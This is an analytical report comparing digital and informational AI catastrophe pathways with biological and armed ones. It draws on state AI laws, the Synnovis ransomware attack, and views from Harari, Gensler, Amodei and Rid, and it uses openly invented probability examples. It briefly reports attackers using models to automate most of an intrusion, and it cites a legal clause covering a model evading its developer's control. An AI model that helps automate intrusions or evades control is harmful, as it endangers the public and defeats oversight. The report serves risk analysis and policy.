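# Will the first large-scale AI catastrophe be purely informational?

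## What counts as an informational harm and as a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a disaster by helping someone deceive a population, empty or freeze a financial system, break into the computers that run a hospital, make a pathogen, or direct a weapon. Researchers, AI companies and governments compare these possibilities using threat models, which are structured accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what could stop it. The term comes from computer security, where it implies an attacker, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "risk pathway modeling" instead. In this report, a threat model may also describe an accident.

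The people who build AI models disagree about which kind of disaster will come first. Some expect a disaster carried out through beliefs, money or software, because the attacker would have nothing to manufacture or transport. Others expect that any event large enough to be called a catastrophe will require pathogens, weapons or robots. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what the words mean. "Informational" has at least two meanings, and published definitions of "catastrophe" differ by a factor of 20,000 or more in the number of victims they require.

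### Two readings of "purely informational"

On the strict reading, a harm is purely informational if it comes about only through changed beliefs. People believe false, misleading or manipulative content and harm themselves or others by acting on it. A harm that involves breaking into a computer does not qualify. The resulting injuries can still be physical. For example, if a rumour sends a crowd rushing towards a locked exit and people are crushed to death, their deaths count as a purely informational harm.

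The wide reading of "informational harm" covers all digital harm, meaning harm done through beliefs, money or software without the attacker handling materials or new machines. It includes ransomware and a trading program that runs out of control.

The two readings can give opposite answers. If the first AI catastrophe were a software attack that shut down a country's payment systems for a month, it would be purely informational in the wide sense but not informational at all in the strict sense. The following sections therefore answer the question for both senses, using "informational" for the strict one and "digital" for the wide one. Existing frameworks disagree on whether to list false belief among the major dangers. Chin reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and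 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chin's own list of six catastrophic risks includes cyber offence but has no category for manipulation.

### Five levels of physical actuation

Physical actuation is action on matter, whether by connected machines, people's hands, laboratories, robots or weapons. The scale below sorts harms by how much physical actuation they need. Its ordering is original to this comparison.

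1. **None.** Data, money or beliefs change, and the attacker needs nothing else to move.
2. **Machines already connected to a network.** The attacker gives commands to equipment that its owner installed and put online, such as a pump or a cold room.
3. **Human intermediaries.** A person carries out physical steps because an AI system or its user persuaded, paid or deceived them.
4. **Materials and laboratories.** Someone has to obtain, make and handle substances.
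5. **Robots and weapons.** Someone has to build or buy machines that move or strike, and bring them to the target.

A robot that an attacker takes over through its owner's network counts as a connected machine, because the attacker did not have to supply the robot.

A recent case illustrates the second level. On 2 November 2026 a cyber incident hit a company that supplies refrigeration equipment to France's national blood service. Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026) reports that it affected the systems that supervise and control cold rooms at three of the service's sites. According to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C* (2026), the intruders changed the temperature settings, reportedly to 110°C, but alarms and staff prevented any loss of plasma.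 Whether or not AI was involved, the attack needed no hardware at the scene beyond what the blood service already had.

The wide reading covers all of the first two levels. It also covers the part of the third in which people act on a false belief using whatever they already have. The strict reading is harder to place, because a belief has no effect until somebody acts on it. An informational harm can stay on the lowest level if the resulting acts are votes or bank transfers, but one that kills requires somebody to act physically. The objection to sorting harms by how physical they are starts from this requirement.

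### How large a catastrophe has to be

A severity threshold is the number of deaths or the amount of loss above which an event counts as a catastrophe. Two American states have written one into law. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which regulates the developers of the largest AI models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill replaces the 2025 wording with a definition of catastrophic risk that matches California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

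*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much higher threshold. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, using a five-step severity scale with "catastrophic" at the top. The experts answered over several rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing the others' answers.

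| Definition | People | Money | Period | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident | Lost share value; conduct outside three listed kinds |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| "Catastrophic" in Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Five years | Direct harm to animals and AI systems |

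The legal thresholds are a political compromise. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 victims, twice the number in the final act, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Under both laws, the harm must be large enough and must also arise from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Spreading falsehoods is not on the list, so a deadly panic that a propagandist used a model to start would not meet the definition, however many people died. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's reading of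 the act, distinguishes the act's focus from concerns about misinformation and privacy. Fraud can qualify because the text counts "theft by false pretense" as theft. If a model cheated people out of $2 billion in one incident without supervision, that would meet the definition.

Both laws include intangible property in "property", so destroyed data can count toward the total, but a fall in the value of shares cannot, even in a stock market crash. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model.

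The experts' scale makes more room for informational harm because it includes anchors for intangible damage, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A campaign of lies could therefore reach the top level without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues concede that these anchors may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial levels also leave a gap. In the paper's notes, "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a $40 billion loss fits neither.

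The choice between a low and a high threshold also favours some pathways over others. In the two state laws, either 50 victims or $1 billion triggers the same clause, which equates to $20 million per victim. The experts' figures equate to $100,000 per death. Moving from the legal threshold to the experts' raises the bar 20,000-fold for deaths but only a hundredfold for money, so the experts' threshold is much easier to reach through a financial disaster than a lethal one. Chin sets the human toll higher still, at "several million fatalities", but also counts severe disruption of the global order as an alternative.

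### Single events and accumulated harm

Both state laws require a "single incident", and neither defines the phrase. Suppose that a model defrauds 100,000 people of $20,000 each, for a total of $2 billion. The frauds would count as a single incident only if a court treated them as one campaign. The expert study had no such requirement. It covered outcomes over five years, and its list of risks includes slow ones such as unemployment and environmental harm.

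Slow harm may matter more in the end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people could lose meaningful control over their institutions through years of delegation, with no acute disaster at the start. But to ask which catastrophe comes first, we need events that can be dated. An event here is all the harm that traces back to one act, one coordinated campaign or one shared fault, even if the losses arrive over months. Harm that builds up from many unconnected acts is accumulated harm, which should be treated separately because it can pass any threshold without anyone being able to say when.

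### When AI is the cause

From here on, an event is AI-caused if it would not have happened at that size without AI. The definition includes size because AI can enlarge a harm that was coming anyway. If a gang could have robbed a thousand people with its old tools but robs fifty thousand with a model's help, AI has turned an ordinary crime into a catastrophe. This test is closely related to uplift, or how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools.

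The state laws set a lower bar. A model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, which it could do even in an attack that would have succeeded without it. Their exclusion for public information resembles the stricter test, but it applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model), so a developer cannot argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

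The stricter test always yields an estimate, because nobody can observe the world without AI. And when two causes were each sufficient for the harm, neither passes the test, so using it to assign blame gives an absurd result. It is better suited to deciding whether an event is evidence about AI at all.

### Bottleneck, speed of damage and detectability

Three criteria make it possible to compare pathways as different as a rumour and a virus. One is the bottleneck, the step that most often stops an attempt or limits its size. AI makes a pathway more dangerous mainly by making that step easier, and help with any other step may change little. For example, a model that writes propaganda a thousand times faster adds little if the main limit was always how many people would believe it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate the initiating failure from its spread, the failure of protective barriers,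 and the loss of any realistic way to recover. They write, "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway."

Speed of damage is the time from the first harmful act until most of the loss has occurred, relative to the time needed to stop it. This comparison matters more than speed alone, because an automatic brake that works in milliseconds can prevent most of a loss that would unfold over seconds, while a year-long response can be too slow for a loss that unfolds over months.

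Detectability is how likely people are to notice a harm before it starts, to notice it while it spreads, and to recognize it and its cause afterwards. A pathway can be easy to detect at one of these stages and hard to detect at another. Reporting rules help only with the later stages. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so neither applies to a harm that nobody has noticed.

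### A worked example: the attack on Synnovis

The company Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. On 3 June 2024 criminals infected its computers with ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The company could then process far fewer tests, and hospitals delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. A year later the trust that runs the hospital confirmed that several factors had contributed to the death, including a long wait, caused by the attack, for a blood test result. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. This report does not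 assume that AI played any part in the attack.

The attack was informational only in the wide sense, since it was purely digital but worked on files and not on anyone's beliefs. It belongs at the very bottom of the scale of actuation because the attackers took away information that doctors needed and did not have to command any machine that touched a patient. Yet a patient died, while the French attack, one level higher, hurt nobody. The level describes what an attacker must do and does not reliably predict how physical the result will be.

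Synnovis was far from a catastrophe by any of the thresholds. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* reports 170 cases of harm to patients after one year, which the health service classed as one severe, 14 moderate and 155 low. Even if every moderate case were legally a serious injury, the total would be 15, while the state laws require more than 50. Digital Health's *Cyber attack cost Synnovis estimated £32.7m in 2024* (2025) reports the company's own estimate of its loss. Clover (2025), a health journalist, found a further £35.7 million in health service papers and warned that the two sums might overlap. Even added together, they are less than a tenth of $1 billion. On the experts' scale, both the money and the single death would rank as "substantial", two steps below the top.

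The attack was a single event by the definition above because all of the harm, which lasted half a year, traces back to one intrusion. If investigators found that the attackers had used a chatbot, we would have to compare the harm with what a criminal could already do with rented tools, since the suspected culprits belong to Qilin, a group that rents out ransomware. It is harder to judge whether the attack caused the patient's death. Satter and Vicens of Reuters noted that the trust did not say what the other contributing factors were, and without them nobody outside the trust can tell whether the patient would have lived had the result come on time.

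The supplier's regional reach limited the harm from this attack, though one case is not enough to tell which step most often stops such attacks. The cancelled appointments were all in south-east London, where hospitals depended on the same laboratory company, Synnovis. This is a small instance of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a supplier. The same intrusion at a supplier with national reach would have spread much further. The damage began with the encryption and built up over weeks of missing test results, faster than Synnovis could repair its systems. Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December.

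Some parts of the attack were easier to detect than others. No one prevented the intrusion, but the company noticed the attack and called in specialists at once. Working out what the thieves had stolen took more than a year because the data was fragmentary and unstructured. Finding a suspect took longer still. *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (The Insider, 2026) reports that police in Osaka detained a man on 26 May 2026 whom German investigators suspect of being a Qilin developer. *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* (Cluley, 2026), citing BBC News, reports that detectives have linked him to the attack on Synnovis, which happened almost two years before he was detained.

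## The case that digital harms will come first

Few people have argued outright that the first AI catastrophe will be digital. Many have warned about false information, finance and cyberattacks, but they mostly discuss how serious or how near a danger is, and seldom whether it would arrive before an engineered pandemic. Still, their warnings share premises that support a general argument about which disaster comes first.

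### False information first

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the most sweeping version of this case. In his 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he observed that people had long feared machines using "physical means to kill, enslave or replace people", but he thought the threat was coming from language instead. He argued that people made laws, religions and money by telling stories, so a machine that tells stories better than people do can affect all of them without any physical action. He called AI a "weapon of mass destruction that can annihilate our mental and social world". At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would take over everything made of words, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

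The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) shows that survey respondents worry about false information, but it is only weak evidence on whether AI will turn it into a catastrophe. Respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation second among global risks for the two years to 2028, cyber insecurity sixth and infectious diseases 27th. However, they ranked the risks by severity rather than by which would come first, and false stories can spread without AI. "Adverse outcomes of AI" was a separate item and came only 30th. The Forum attributes this to respondents either seeing such outcomes as distant or counting them under other headings, such as misinformation.

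### Finance first

Gizmodo reported that in 2023 Gary Gensler called it "nearly unavoidable" that AI would trigger a financial crisis within ten years unless regulators acted. At the time, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets. MIT Sloan quotes him as referring to "the crisis of 2032 or 2028".

Gensler (2023), in *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, explained that if many firms build on one or two AI models, or buy data from the same supplier, they receive the same signal and make the same decision at the same moment. This kind of correlated failure can happen without an attacker. Each firm's own risk controls may work well and still miss the danger, because it lies in what all the firms do together.

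Central bankers raised similar concerns in 2026. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November that AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, could move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also worried about traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Four days later, Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported a warning from Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank that rapid advances in AI pose several risks to financial stability.

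Harari thinks finance suits AI because "it's only data" (quoted by the Christian charity CARE, 2023). He told Edwards (2024), in an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that money works only while everybody believes the same story about it, and that AI could invent financial products no human can understand, let alone regulate. The economist Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, makes a more technical argument about trust. People rely on experts and institutions for understanding they lack, and he argues that AI agents disrupt this arrangement. For both men, a financial crisis would be partly a crisis of belief, which makes the informational and financial pathways harder to separate.

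Thomas (2026) addresses the question of order directly in a magazine column, *Where will AI strike first?* He calls a market meltdown the "frontrunner" among pessimists but names none of them. He himself bets on the collapse of the film and video-game industries.

### Cyber first

In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance officials about the most advanced AI models. He warned that they could materially increase cyber risk across the financial system by making attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes him as saying that these risks "will not respect national borders". TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports that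 he is also concerned about a purely financial risk, that concentrated and intertwined investments could lead to a market correction.

Authorities in the United States, Australia and Singapore issued urgent warnings after the release of two models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The source is the OECD's *Advanced AI Models Spark Global Cybersecurity and Financial System Fears*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the summary, which does not name the agencies, so it is weak evidence of their exact views. The database classes the episode as a hazard, meaning harm was plausible but had not happened.

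In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the case in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

### Shared premises and the evidence for them

All three versions assume that a harmful method, such as a convincing lie or a working scam, can be copied a thousand times for almost no extra money or effort. They also assume that the targets are connected, so that one success can spread through a shared platform, supplier or market. Finally, they assume that AI systems already act in these domains, so the harm wouldn't require a new kind of machine. Gensler's examples from 2023 included opening accounts, checking compliance and trading.

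The remaining premise is that people already misuse AI in these ways. Bengio and colleagues assessed evidence published before December 2025 and found it much stronger for some misuses than for others.

| Misuse | Strongest evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images | Many documented cases, including executives who sent millions to impostors | How common and how costly the harm is; victims are often too embarrassed to report it |
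| Influence and manipulation | Experiments in which AI changed people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans did | Whether it works outside the laboratory, where documented use is not yet widespread |
| Cyberattacks | Strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of relevant knowledge; one study that found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks, after earlier ones found little or none | How far material barriers still hold people back |

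The table supports the digital-first view up to a point. Real criminals are using AI for fraud and hacking, while the evidence on biological weapons comes from tests. But part of that contrast reflects what researchers can study. Bengio and colleagues note that a realistic experiment on weapons could break national laws or international treaties, and that governments classify much of the relevant data. Fraud is easier to document because victims can go to the police or a newspaper. The limited public evidence on weapons is therefore only a weak reason to think the danger is small.

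This record supports the finance-first view less than the other two views. A crash caused by herding is an accident, so a catalogue of misuse would not contain it, and none of the review's eight risk chapters is about financial stability. The cyber evidence is already dated. By the end of 2025, nobody had reported a real cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help, but Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber came later.

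### The limiting-step argument

Documented misuse shows where AI is causing harm now, but predicting that the first catastrophe will be digital also requires a reason to expect physical pathways to take longer. The best available reason is arithmetical.

Suppose that an attack has three steps: learning what to do, obtaining materials, and carrying out the work. An attacker without AI has a 0.1 chance of managing the first. Having done so, the attacker has a 0.2 chance of managing the second, and then a 0.2 chance of managing the third. (These numbers are invented and describe no real weapon.) The attack works only if every step does, so the chances multiply:

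0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, or one attempt in 250.

Suppose an AI system is a good teacher and raises the first chance to 0.5. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, or one attempt in 50. A perfect teacher would raise the first chance to 1 and the overall chance to 0.04, or one attempt in 25. Learning was the hardest of the three steps, but even with it removed, 24 attempts in 25 would still fail at one of the two steps that AI did not change.

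A pathway with fewer physical steps has a higher maximum chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of learning the necessary skills, and a perfect AI teacher raises that to 1. If one physical step with a 0.2 chance of success remains, the teacher raises the overall chance from 0.02 to 0.2. If no physical step remains, the overall chance rises from 0.1 to 1. The teacher multiplies the chance by ten in every case, so the argument shows that a digital attacker faces fewer obstacles after getting AI's help, not that AI increases digital danger by a larger factor.

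Software can be copied at little cost, so a digital attacker can also make repeated attempts. If ten independent attempts each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For an attacker who also needs materials and has a 0.04 chance each time, it is about 34%. That attacker will probably not get ten attempts, since each one costs money and risks attracting attention.

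### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid if each one is the chance of passing that step given that the attacker passed the earlier ones. The result can be wrong if an analyst instead estimates each step separately, as an average over all attackers, and multiplies the averages.

In a hypothetical set of ten groups, one is capable enough to pass all three steps. The other nine would certainly fail the first, but if someone else completed it for them, they would have a one-in-nine chance of passing each later step. The average chances of passing the three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, as before, and their product is still 0.004. But a randomly chosen group has a 0.1 chance of succeeding, which is 25 times higher, because the same group passes every step.

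This weakens the argument as a way of estimating risk, since physical attacks could be far more likely than the product suggests. It has less effect on the claim about what AI adds. If a perfect teacher now gets all ten groups past the first step, the overall chance rises only from 0.1 to about 0.11, because the capable group did not need the lesson and the others mostly fail at later steps. The result would be very different if AI made the capable group more ambitious or let it work faster. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or mainly enable novices.

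### When AI helps with more than knowledge

The ceiling of 0.04 holds only if AI doesn't help with the physical steps. If AI raises the chance of completing the first step to 0.5 and doubles the chance for each of the other two to 0.4, the product is 0.08, twice what perfect help with the first step alone would give.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can supply some of the practical know-how that people usually gain only at the laboratory bench, and that AI agents can now operate laboratory equipment. Defenders of the digital-first view can answer that someone with AI advice must still obtain any regulated materials or equipment, and some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite do regard this as a serious obstacle for novices. That answer is reasonable for now, but it depends on current conditions at laboratories and suppliers, which could change.

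Digital pathways also have limiting steps. A lie has to reach people, and they have to believe it and act on it. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of an audience often costs more than producing it, and that people who hear competing views may discount any single source. They also cite a figure that around 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated. The need to reach and convince people is a serious weakness in the argument that false information will cause the first catastrophe. Harari answers that AI will take over the convincing too. He expects machines to form intimate relationships with millions of people and use their trust to change their opinions.

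Cyberattacks also have many steps, and Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems often lost their way in long sequences of them. But nearly all of the steps take place in software, so a more capable model can improve the odds of success at nearly every step at once. The share of steps that AI can help with matters more than the number of steps, so the argument fits the cyber-first version best. The finance-first version hardly needs the argument, because nobody is trying to cause a herding crash.

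### Frequent harm and catastrophic harm

The calculation must also include the chance that a successful attempt crosses the severity threshold. A successful scam may cost only one family its savings, and a million such scams by unconnected criminals would be accumulated harm rather than a single event.

That factor can reverse the order. Suppose a digital attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, but only one success in 10,000 is catastrophic. Suppose a physical attempt has a 0.004 chance of success, and one success in 20 is catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe per attempt is then 0.00002 for the digital pathway and 0.0002 for the physical one, which is ten times as high even though physical attempts fail far more often.

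Supporters of the digital-first view have two replies. First, the digital pathway in this example becomes as likely as the physical one to produce a catastrophe once there are ten digital attempts for every physical one, and the real ratio could be much higher because copying is so easy. Second, "one in 10,000" is too low because targets are connected. Gensler's fear of firms that share a model and Bailey's fear of attacks that cross borders both give reason to expect a few enormous failures, even if most stay small.

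Neither reply settles how bad the worst digital event would be. Harari himself told The Guardian, in *AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic’ Financial Crisis, Says Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), that a financial crisis created by AI would not destroy civilisation, "at least not directly". A crisis on the scale of 2008 would easily pass a threshold of $100 billion. It would pass a threshold of a million deaths only if it led to something else, such as war or famine, which would involve physical action as well as beliefs and money.

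## The case that biological or armed attacks will come first

Those who worry most about pathogens and weapons start from the number of people an attack could kill. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considered how individuals and small groups might use AI for destruction, and called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". He argued that a biological attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against. He mentioned cyberattacks only briefly, although AI-led ones had already happened on a large scale, because he thought them much less likely to kill and saw some hope that defenders could keep up. In September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

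In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) argues that better vaccines and drugs will not be enough, because defences that usually work against "blind evolution" will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and design around them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he expects that within a year they could pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, and his example, like Esvelt's, is biological. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in September of "killer robots". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that experts and European leaders consider such machines either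 a reality already or very close.

These people warn about how bad an attack would be or how near the danger is, but none of them says outright that a physical catastrophe will come before a digital one. Their reasons do support an argument for that order, though. If only pathogens and weapons can kill on a very large scale, the first event to do so will involve one or the other.

### Whether code can kill

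The war scholar Thomas Rid made the most careful case for the first half of that argument, well before today's AI. In *More Attacks, Less Violence*, Rid (2013) pointed out that computer code cannot directly harm a living body, only a machine that a computer controls. Because code "does not come with its own explosive charge", an attacker who wants to kill with it has to find a machine that already contains enough force or energy and turn it against people. Rid also argued that cyberattacks make conflict less violent, since a saboteur who works remotely can disable a factory without damaging it or meeting anyone there.

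Rid was responding to official warnings such as that of Leon Panetta, then the director of the CIA, who told a congressional committee in February 2011 that "the next Pearl Harbor could very well be a cyber attack". The web page for Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* repeats the warning. The Dish's *Stop Worrying About Cyber Warfare?* (2012) reprints a passage in which Rid said, a year after Panetta spoke, that no known cyberattack had killed or injured anyone, or damaged a building. John Arquilla, who introduced the concept of cyberwar, answered with the attacks on Estonia in 2007. That example is relevant to whether a war has to be violent, but it is not a case of a cyberattack killing anyone.

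Very few deaths are known to have resulted from cyberattacks. The first known case, a death during the Synnovis attack, came twelve years after Rid's statement. The true number must be higher, because a patient whose treatment is delayed by an attack dies of the illness, and few people will think to blame the attack. Even so, it would have to be many orders of magnitude higher to approach a million.

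But the Synnovis case exposes a gap in Rid's reasoning, because the harm came from missing information rather than from a machine turned against the patient. Cities depend on continuous supplies of power, water, food and medical care, so an attacker might kill people by interrupting them, without using explosives. LSE's *Book Review* of Rid's 2013 book identified a related weakness, that he had not worked out what physical violence in war consists of.

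Part of Rid's explanation may also be going out of date. He described damaging industrial equipment through software as highly specialized work that attackers have to tailor to each target. If few cyberattacks have killed people because few attackers have that skill, an AI system that supplies it could make deadly cyberattacks more common. Amodei makes the same argument about biology and says that much of it applies to cyberattacks too. The rarity of deadly attacks in the past is therefore weak reassurance about either kind of attack.

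### One release and no further effort

Unlike a bomb, a contagious agent keeps spreading after its release without further work from the attacker. According to Amodei, this puts defenders at a disadvantage because they have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people, and usually do so too slowly to prevent much of the damage.

An epidemic could pass the experts' threshold of a million deaths within months. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each patient infects two others and each round of infection takes five days. After 26 rounds, or 130 days, about 134 million people have caught the disease. If it kills one in 100, 1.3 million people die. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the attacker would not have to do any more work as the death toll grew.

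The calculation depends heavily on how contagious the agent is. If every ten patients infect only nine others, the outbreak dies out after an average of ten cases for each original one. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) notes that H5N1 bird flu is fatal in roughly half of human cases and almost nobody is immune to it, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people. None of the attacks by individuals and cults that Amodei lists used a contagious agent.

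Esvelt's historical example supports both sides. The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of researchers on biological weapons and developed a strain of smallpox for war. In 1971 an outbreak in the town of Aralsk, which researchers later linked to a weapons test, led to an emergency lockdown and a vaccination campaign. The authorities hid the episode for decades. This shows that states can weaponize pathogens and conceal a release, but the outbreak did not become a pandemic, even though smallpox is contagious and deadly. Esvelt would presumably answer that a smallpox vaccine already existed, and that a competent attacker would choose or design a pathogen that vaccines do not stop.

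Computer worms spread by copying themselves, as pathogens do, but engineers can send a fix over the same networks that carried the worm, whereas health workers have to reach each person. Armed machines do not copy themselves, so this argument supports the view only for biological attacks.

### Recoverability

Recoverability is how fully and quickly people can restore what they lost. Death is irreversible, whereas an owner with backups can restore deleted files, a bank can correct a falsified balance, and a government can compensate the bank's customers.

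Digital losses often take time to grow, so a quick repair can keep them below the threshold for a catastrophe. This is a reason to expect a biological or armed attack to reach the threshold first. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of $1 billion, and an attack on a payment system costs the public $200 million a day. If engineers restore the system after three days, the loss is $600 million and the event doesn't count as a catastrophe, but after six days the loss would be $1.2 billion. Investigators can also reduce a financial loss afterward by recovering stolen money, whereas deaths can't be reversed.

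The argument from recoverability has limits. Stolen medical records cannot be made private again, and a company that goes bankrupt during an outage may not reopen when the systems are restored. Synnovis eventually restored its services, but that could not reverse the patient's death. Recoverability mainly distinguishes death from other kinds of loss, so it favours the physical-first view only if physical attacks are the ones that kill in large numbers.

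### Armed machines that already exist

In the limiting-step argument for digital harm, each physical step gives an attack another chance to fail. An army that already owns thousands of armed drones has most of those steps behind it, because the state has designed the machines, paid for them and moved them into position. The remaining step is the decision to fire, which software can make.

Amodei thinks the misuse of AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than lone attackers, and he lists autonomous weapons first among the tools for it. He imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army or follow every citizen. In January 2026 he wrote that the war in Ukraine had already made drone warfare a reality, although the drones were not yet fully autonomous.

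Autonomous weapons could also make wars easier to start. A government that risks machines instead of soldiers may face less opposition at home. And if two rivals automate their responses, a false alarm could set off fighting that escalates too fast for officers to stop.

However, deaths from an armed attack are harder to attribute to AI than deaths from most other pathways, because armies killed millions with rifles and artillery long before AI. If a war with autonomous drones killed 100,000 people, historians could argue for decades over whether a war without them would have killed as many. AI's role would be much clearer if an automated system acted on a false alarm that people would not have acted on.

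### More people who could try

Sceptics can object that biological attacks have long been possible but have stayed extremely rare. Amodei answers that AI could make attempts more frequent as well as more damaging. He argues that few people now have both the ability and the motive. Someone who could release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. An AI system that guides novices through the work would give the loner that ability.

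In 2022, before the current models existed, Esvelt predicted a similar change. He wrote in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly.

Another invented example shows how much the number of capable people could matter. Suppose that 10,000 people are able to attempt an attack, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and that one attempt in 100 becomes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe within five years is about 0.05%. If AI raises the number of capable people to ten million and nothing else changes, there are about 50 attempts in five years, and the chance that at least one becomes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The newcomers would probably be less likely to succeed. But even if only one in 10,000 of their attempts became a catastrophe,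 the five-year chance would be about 0.5%, ten times the original figure.

All of this assumes that AI can get a novice through the practical work. Panjabi, who led biosecurity policy at the White House, doubts that it can yet. A person still needs synthesized DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and Panjabi writes that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers".

Amodei takes more seriously the objection that people who could carry out an attack may not want to. A pathogen might infect the attacker, it does not suit military-style fantasies of violence, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for months of work. He replies that organized terrorists do have that patience, and that the motive needs to arise only once. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

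### The worst event and the first event

How bad a biological attack would be does not directly affect when it would happen. Suppose physical and digital catastrophes each occur at random, at steady average rates of *p* and *d* per year. The chance that the first one is physical is then *p* / (*p* + *d*). Severity affects this chance only through the threshold for a large-scale catastrophe, which determines which events count towards each rate.

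| What counts as a catastrophe | Digital events per year (*d*) | Physical events per year (*p*) | Chance that the first is physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of more than $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.02 | 17% |
| More than a million deaths | 0.001 | 0.01 | 91% |

The rates are made up, but they show why the view is strong when a catastrophe means mass death and weak when it means financial loss, because many digital events could cost $1 billion but few could kill a million people. The formula also qualifies Amodei's point about attempts. More frequent physical attacks make the first catastrophe more likely to be physical only if AI increases the physical rate by a larger factor than the digital rate.

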